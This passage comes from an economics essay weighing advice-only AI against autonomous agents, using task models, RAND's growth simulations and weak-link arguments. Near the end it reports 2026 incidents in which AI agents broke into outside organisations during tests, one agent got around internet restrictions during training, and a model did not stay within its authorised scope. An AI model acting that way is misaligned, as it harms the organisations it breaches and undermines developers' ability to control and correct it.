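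- *Opportunity judgment* is the ability to notice something worth improving.
- *Implementation skill* determines how likely an improvement is to succeed for a given amount of effort.
- *Payoff judgment* is the ability to know which action to take once the situation is clear, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis.

In the simplest version, the person notices an opportunity with probability γ in each round and stops after failing to notice one. If each opportunity brings a net benefit of M, the expected total is

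$$V = \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose a tool raises M from $10,000 to $15,000. A person with γ = 0.5 can expect one improvement, so the tool is worth $5,000 to them. A person with γ = 0.8 can expect four, so it is worth $20,000 to them. The tool therefore helps people with good opportunity judgment most. It generally helps people with good implementation skill least, because it does part of what they already do well. In one version of the model, someone with half the skill gets twice the benefit per opportunity.

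Payoff judgment usually makes the tool more valuable as well. An AI that can tell two diseases apart is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know how to treat either. The exception is when people rely on the tool and reduce their own effort so much that their work succeeds less often than before.

This could explain why AI advice helped inexperienced support workers most, since they lacked implementation skill. It could also explain why AI advice seems to have favoured stronger business owners in Kenya, where the work required more judgment. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tranchero, in which data-driven predictions increased innovation more at companies with deeper knowledge of their field. For KoBold, the model implies that drilling advice is worth most to a company whose geologists can form good hypotheses and recognise prospects worth developing.

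However, "implementation" in this model is mostly mental work, such as calculations, drawings or diagnoses. The model shows that a tool which takes over mental work makes judgment more valuable, but it doesn't show that a firm can easily buy the physical execution that follows.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive. An automated system relies on judgment that somebody specified in advance, so it will miss some opportunities that a person would notice. If it detects an opportunity with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, it makes 1.5 improvements on average instead of four, and each would have to be worth 2.7 times as much to compensate. As the tool improves, the person using it gets more from each opportunity, so the automated system has to deliver more to match that person. But this result assumes that the system's judgment does not improve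 along with the tool. If the same advance in AI improves both, automation could become more attractive.

### Using the same answer many times

Advice can also be valuable because many people can use it. Two companies can use the same geological theory at once, which they can't do with a drill. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that information often costs very little to pass on, however much it cost to produce. Paul Romer made this property central to his theory of economic growth in 1990.

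Suppose an AI study costs $20 million and shows which kind of rock is most likely to contain lithium. If it adds $2 million to the profit of each company that uses it, it is a bad investment for one company alone, but it adds $100 million in total if 50 companies use it. Each company still has to pay for its own drilling, so the total cost of execution grows with the number of users while the cost of the study doesn't.

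A map of one deposit is less reusable, because only the company with the mining rights can profit from it. Arrow also noted that information is hard to sell, since buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. KoBold avoids this problem by using its technology only on projects in which it owns a share. That lets it profit from its advice but limits how many others can use it. Public geological data are easier to share, and IIMP's paper recommends that countries digitise theirs and make them freely available.

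Advice is easier to reuse than action when the answer is the same for many people but each of them has to do separate physical work. It doesn't have this advantage when the whole job is done on a computer, because an AI agent's software is also easy to copy.

### When information is the scarce input

The opposing view is correct when each decision has high stakes, acting on it takes few steps, the firm can hire people to carry them out, and the advice changes what the firm does. The ten flagged sites meet all four conditions. The company makes ten choices, worth an average of $5 million each, and can pay a contractor to drill.

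The view does not hold if the same gain is spread over too many actions. For example, placing the 5,000 small castings orders cost more than the better price saved.

Good advice can also fail to make money for mining companies when many of them get the same advice. If they all try to hire the same few rigs, the price of drilling a site could rise from $5 million to $10 million, making the flagged sites unprofitable for them. The advice would still help the world find more copper, but the rig owners would get the money. Eventually somebody would build more rigs, though training skilled crews might take longer.

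Finally, firms may have reasons not to follow good advice. Mern and colleagues point out that small exploration companies often depend on investors who provide more money after an encouraging result. Such a company may prefer to drill where it already expects rich ore, even if a hole elsewhere would reveal more about the deposit. A program that recommends the more informative hole is worth little to that company, even if the company could easily hire a rig to drill it.

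## Economic models that compare advising AI with acting AI

A study of one company can't show how AI advice affects wages or prices when many firms use it, as in the competition for drilling rigs. Models of a whole economy can include these effects. Two recent models compare AI that only advises with AI that acts, and in both, output is higher when AI acts. A third model is about how fast an economy can grow while people still have to do some of the tasks. In all three, much of the result follows from what the economists assume about human labor.

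### When the AI can only help

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which people take hard problems to someone who knows more. Everyone has one unit of time and a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. Someone with z = 0.3 can solve 30% of problems. A worker spends all their time on one piece of work, such as drafting a contract, which comes with one problem. The worker produces one unit of output if they solve the problem and nothing if they don't.

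A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up a share h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Since workers with knowledge z get stuck on a share 1−z of problems, one solver can support

$$n(z) = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. If h is 0.5, a solver can support two workers who know nothing, or four who can solve half of their problems.

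In this model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, but advice-only AI can only be a solver. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so some is left over after the AI has helped everyone who wants help. Autonomous agents use this leftover computing power to work alone, but it sits idle when AI can only advise, so output is always lower than with autonomous AI.

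Idle computing power also makes advice cheap, which is good for the people who need it most. Suppose a firm rents an AI solver with knowledge a, at a price r, to support n workers. The workers produce na in total, and competition drives the firm's profit to zero, so each worker's wage is

$$w = a - \frac{r}{n}$$

Suppose a = 0.85, h = 0.5 and workers know nothing, so that n = 2. An autonomous agent could produce 0.85 by working alone, so its owner won't rent it out as a solver for less. The two workers together produce 1.7, of which the owner receives 0.85 and each worker earns 0.425. An advice-only AI has no other use, so its price falls to zero and each worker earns 0.85, twice as much.

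Solving the whole model with these values, and with knowledge spread evenly across the population, gives the following results:

| | No AI | Advice-only AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Income from each unit of computing power | – | 0 | 0.85 |

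In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI because they can supervise large teams of agents. Advice-only AI competes with them as advisers and does none of their routine work. But people as a whole earn about 22% more with advice-only AI, and Ide and Talamàs prove that it maximises labor income in the model. The extra output from autonomous AI goes to whoever owns the computing power, so most people would benefit from it only if they owned some of that computing power or the government redistributed the income.

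The extra output depends almost entirely on the amount of computing power. With one autonomous agent per person, output per person is 1.56 (0.71 in wages and 0.85 for the agent's owner), compared with 0.87 for advice-only AI. With ten agents per person, output rises to 9.2 per person. This assumes that there is always more work worth doing. Ide and Talamàs also consider a case in which computing power exceeds the available work. In that case, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

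Advice-only AI still raises output by 26% compared with no AI, because workers solve more of their problems and most of the human solvers can go back to producing things. The share of people who are solvers falls from 24% to 2%. But the model assumes that each person can do only one piece of work, so even perfect advice could raise output per person only to 1, which is 44% more than without AI. This limit is a pure case of claim (a).

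In this model, an AI that only gives advice is worth nothing if it can solve fewer than 36% of problems, because the least knowledgeable workers already earn 0.36 with a human solver's help. An autonomous agent with the same knowledge would still add to output by working alone, but it could make the least knowledgeable people poorer because the best human solvers would switch from helping them to supervising AI.

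The model leaves out the problems that mattered most in medicine and in the Kenyan business trial. Its workers always know when they need help, describe the problem correctly and follow the advice. Nobody acts on a wrong answer from the AI or has to check an agent's work. These assumptions probably make the model overstate the benefits of both AI that advises and AI that acts.

The gains to novices in call centres support the model's prediction about advice, but the evidence for its predictions about autonomous AI is weaker. Ide and Talamàs cite a fall in job advertisements for entry-level office work after ChatGPT appeared, but other changes in the economy could have caused the fall. They also cite a 2024 study of materials scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but MIT, where he had been a student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

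### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, estimates how much economic growth could differ between "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and "Agent World", where AI can replace any worker. In Agent World, firms can create more agents by buying more computing power.

Output in the two worlds is

$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}(A L)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\left[A(L + \omega N)\right]^{1-\alpha}$$

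K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The exponent α is 0.35. If an economy with 100 million workers adds 100 million agents that can each do the work of two people, its effective workforce triples. Output doubles even if physical capital and technology stay the same.

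New technology comes from research:

$$\dot{A} = \lambda R A^{\phi}$$

Here Ȧ is the increase in technology each year, R is the research effort and λ measures how productive research is. Sytsma sets φ at about 0.45. Because this is below 1, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain by about a third. With R_H human researchers and R_AI agents doing research, the research effort is

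$$R_{\text{tool}} = (1+\psi_T)R_H, \qquad R_{\text{agent}} = R_H + \psi_A R_{AI}$$

A tool adds the equivalent of 0.1 to 0.9 of a researcher to each human researcher, so a million researchers with tools count as at most 1.9 million. Each agent counts as 1 to 20 researchers, and the number of agents has no fixed limit.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random:

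| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times as large in Agent World as in Tool World, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise the average a lot. Compounding the median growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of about 1.65. In 2% of the simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

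Sytsma says it is unsurprising that Agent World usually wins, because Tool World's growth by definition depends on the human population. The size of Agent World's lead depends mainly on how many agents a unit of computing power can support. Sytsma uses a range of 0.00001 to 0.01 for this number and says there is no direct evidence for any value in that range. Another important factor is the share of GDP that goes into computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3%, close to the recent level, to 10%, which he compares to a wartime effort.

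Sytsma also finds that agents add little to growth when they make up less than a quarter of researchers, but more than 25 percentage points a year by 2045 when they make up over 90%. He suggests that partial adoption may capture only a small part of the benefit. But the share of agents is a result of each simulation, not something Sytsma set. It is high in the simulations where agents are cheap and capable, and growth would have been faster in those anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if a government limited agents to a quarter of research jobs.

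### Do tools really add so little?

In Tool World, AI affects the economy only by helping researchers. An AI adviser in the model doesn't help a support worker answer more questions or a clinician make fewer mistakes. The model therefore leaves out most of the benefits found in the earlier cases, including the better choices that claim (b) depends on.

Even a modest direct benefit to workers' productivity would change the result. If AI advice made every worker 15% more productive, as it did at the American support company, output would rise by about 10% at once and by 15% once investment caught up. Both figures are several times the 3% that tools add by 2045 in RAND's model. Few jobs are as well suited to AI advice as technical support, but an average gain of only about 5% would double the benefit of tools.

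Sytsma's calibration may also hide part of the benefit. He chooses λ so that technology grows by 0.9% in 2025, and attributes this growth to human researchers and "whatever AI assistance is assumed in 2025". Any help that AI tools already give is therefore included in the baseline.

As a rough estimate, if the 0.9% came from human researchers alone and each tool added half a researcher, technology would begin to grow by 1.35% a year. By 2045, GDP would be about 7% higher than without AI, or about 11% higher if investment kept pace. Even with the 11% gain, Agent World's average GDP would be 3.3 times Tool World's, so this correction matters far more to the value of tools than to the gap between tools and agents.

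*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives a far higher estimate of what AI instructions could do. They argue that very advanced AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, even before robots took over the manual work.

Much of that increase could come from people changing jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of workers do physical work and everyone else joins them because AI has taken over the thinking. The physical workforce triples, so each worker has to become 3.3 times as productive for output to rise tenfold. They would also need more machines and materials, and the new workers would need training.

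No experiment has come close to a gain of this size. The Indian factories' 17% gain would have to compound about 15 times to raise output tenfold. But Davidson and Hadshar assume that future AI will be vastly more capable than the best human engineers, and the consultants in those factories were not.

The scenario also gives AI more than an advisory role. To run the offices while people work in the factories, AI must place orders, send instructions and manage schedules. If it could only give advice, someone would have to stay in the office to do these things. The estimate is still a useful challenge to RAND's model, because it shows how much depends on whether advice can make manual work more productive.

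### How much safety would make up the difference?

Sytsma calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, as a single sum, to justify giving up the extra growth. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk, and the higher one is for a planner who worries about it much less.

These figures may seem small for an economy that could be 3.55 times as large because Agent World usually starts to pull ahead only after 10 to 15 years, and Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year. A dollar of output in 2045 therefore counts as only 21 cents today. The calculation also stops in 2045. If he assumes the difference in growth continues after that, the required benefit rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

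US policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million. Charles Jones uses this figure to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person, slightly more than a year's GDP per person. By this standard, limiting AI to advice would be worth its economic cost up to 2045 if it reduced the risk of human extinction by roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points. People disagree widely about whether agents add that much risk and whether banning them would remove it.

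Sytsma doesn't include any such risk in Agent World. He assumes that agents are safe, that society adapts to them smoothly, and that nobody has to shut them down. He acknowledges these assumptions and describes the result as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast.

Events in 2026 make the assumption that agents are safe look optimistic. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured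 tests.

Such incidents also delay the benefits of agents. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, another of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, and the company then said it would pause other training, evaluation and inference involving tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

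These incidents show that developers could not reliably keep their most advanced agents within limits in 2026, and that fixing the problem takes time that isn't included in RAND's model. The incidents happened during testing and training, so they don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary businesses. They also don't show that a catastrophe is likely.

Sytsma estimates what such delays might cost. He finds that if agents could start to copy themselves a year earlier, it would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or 5% for each month. That is probably too high, because he calculates it by moving the whole economy forward one year from that point, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. The same method would give a value of nearly 20% of GDP for an economy that grew by 1.8% a year without AI. The remaining 40% is still a large incentive to hurry, but a delay of a few months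 to make agents safer would cost much less than giving them up until 2045.

### When people do the last few tasks

RAND's model has no weak links in production, because an agent can replace a person completely. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much slower if agents still needed people to do part of the work. Jones and Tonetti model that situation, with machines improving quickly at some tasks while people do the rest, though they don't compare tools with agents.

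For each task i, output is

$$Y_i = \psi_{Ki}K_i + \psi_{Li}L_i$$

where K and L are the machines and people assigned to the task, and the two ψ terms are their productivity. A machine can therefore replace a person within a task, and firms make the switch when the machine becomes cheaper. The tasks themselves combine according to the weak-link formula, with σ = 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti first apply the model to the past. Machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. But most productivity growth came from automating new tasks. If firms had stopped doing that in 1950 and only used better machines for the tasks already automated, at least 87% of the productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened.

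This is the best historical evidence for claim (a). Advice-only AI resembles a machine that gets better at a fixed set of tasks. If the past is a guide, better advice will eventually add little unless machines also take over more of the execution. The comparison isn't exact, because good advice can reduce the amount of execution needed, while a better combine harvester doesn't reduce the need for elder care.

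The historical figures are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated and when, and call this their "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people. With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth would then be at least 57% instead of 87%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes only about half of past economic growth to automation, though that may refer to total growth, not just productivity growth.

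The same formula shows how little AI might raise output if it could do only cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti assume that such work accounts for a third of GDP and that AI becomes infinitely good at it. Output rises by only 18%, because everything else stays the same. If the people who had done this work moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labor available there, output would rise by about 48%. So even AI agents that did every office job would not by themselves make the economy grow explosively.

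Physical automation would add more, but the tasks left to people would still limit the gains. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of all tasks, output would rise about 3.6-fold and then grow only as fast as people got better at the other 5%. In RAND's model, AI agents raise average GDP by almost the same factor in 20 years, though the match is a coincidence. They do this without infinite productivity because they don't have to leave any tasks to people.

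### Slow growth, then an explosion

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model, and it depends on the same tasks as the rest of the economy. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. But ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same amount of research adds only a quarter as much to it.

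Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions of the future. In one, machines keep improving at the pace typical of US private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. These results come from their draft of March 2026:

| | Automation continues as before | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
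| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income per person | 13% higher in 2060 than with steady growth | Infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

In Jones's slides from May, the 13% gain becomes 15%, and the highest growth rate marked for the faster version is 13% instead of 9.6%. In both sets of figures, growth speeds up slowly because a shrinking set of human tasks holds it back, and it explodes only when machines take over the last of those tasks.

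An economy in which AI was permanently limited to giving advice would resemble one in which people must always do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti model this case with people doing 3% of tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines eventually take over that 3%. If every industry improves as fast as computers, the difference appears well before 2060.

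But a ban on AI that acts would probably leave people with far more than 3% of tasks. The economists estimate that people still did about 19% in 2023. Ordinary robots and software would take over some of these even under a ban, so the growth lost to the ban would depend on how many tasks only an AI agent could do. The model doesn't estimate that number, so it can't be used to calculate how much growth would be lost if AI only gave advice. It shows only that the loss could be small for decades and eventually become enormous.

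### How long will human tasks hold growth back?

Jones and Tonetti's critics mostly dispute how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that human labor limits growth today but expects robots to match a typical human at general labor by about the end of the decade. Constraints such as energy would then limit growth instead, and the economy would grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor compares this with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, citing a version of their paper that uses an elasticity of 0.2.

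Bayesian Investor argues that historical data can't show the effect of AI that learns many different tasks, partly because the data end between 2017 and 2023. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown quickly since then. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from the past. But rewiring an old house or caring for a confused patient at night takes much more than passing cognitive tests, and Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing both jobs for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks robots are held back mostly by ordinary hardware engineering problems, but solving those problems and producing the hardware in large numbers could still take years.

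Bayesian Investor predicts fast growth because robots will carry out the work. Even if that is right, it doesn't favour advice-only AI, because the argument implies that growth would be much slower if people had to keep doing the work. The disagreement is about when a ban on AI acting would become expensive.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Economists who consider weak links serious have projected that AI would raise output by about 4% by 2040, while many AI researchers and company executives expect large effects within years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can become explosive even when bottlenecks remain, if firms automate tasks quickly enough.

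Weak links may also cause the dangers of AI to appear before its large benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that those benefits have to wait until machines can do nearly everything, but damage to one essential link can quickly harm the whole economy. For example, someone could hack the financial system using an AI that programs better than any human. If Jones is right about the timing, delaying AI agents would at first lose little growth and avoid some of the risk. It wouldn't prevent all misuse, because a person could still carry out an attack that an advice-only AI had explained.
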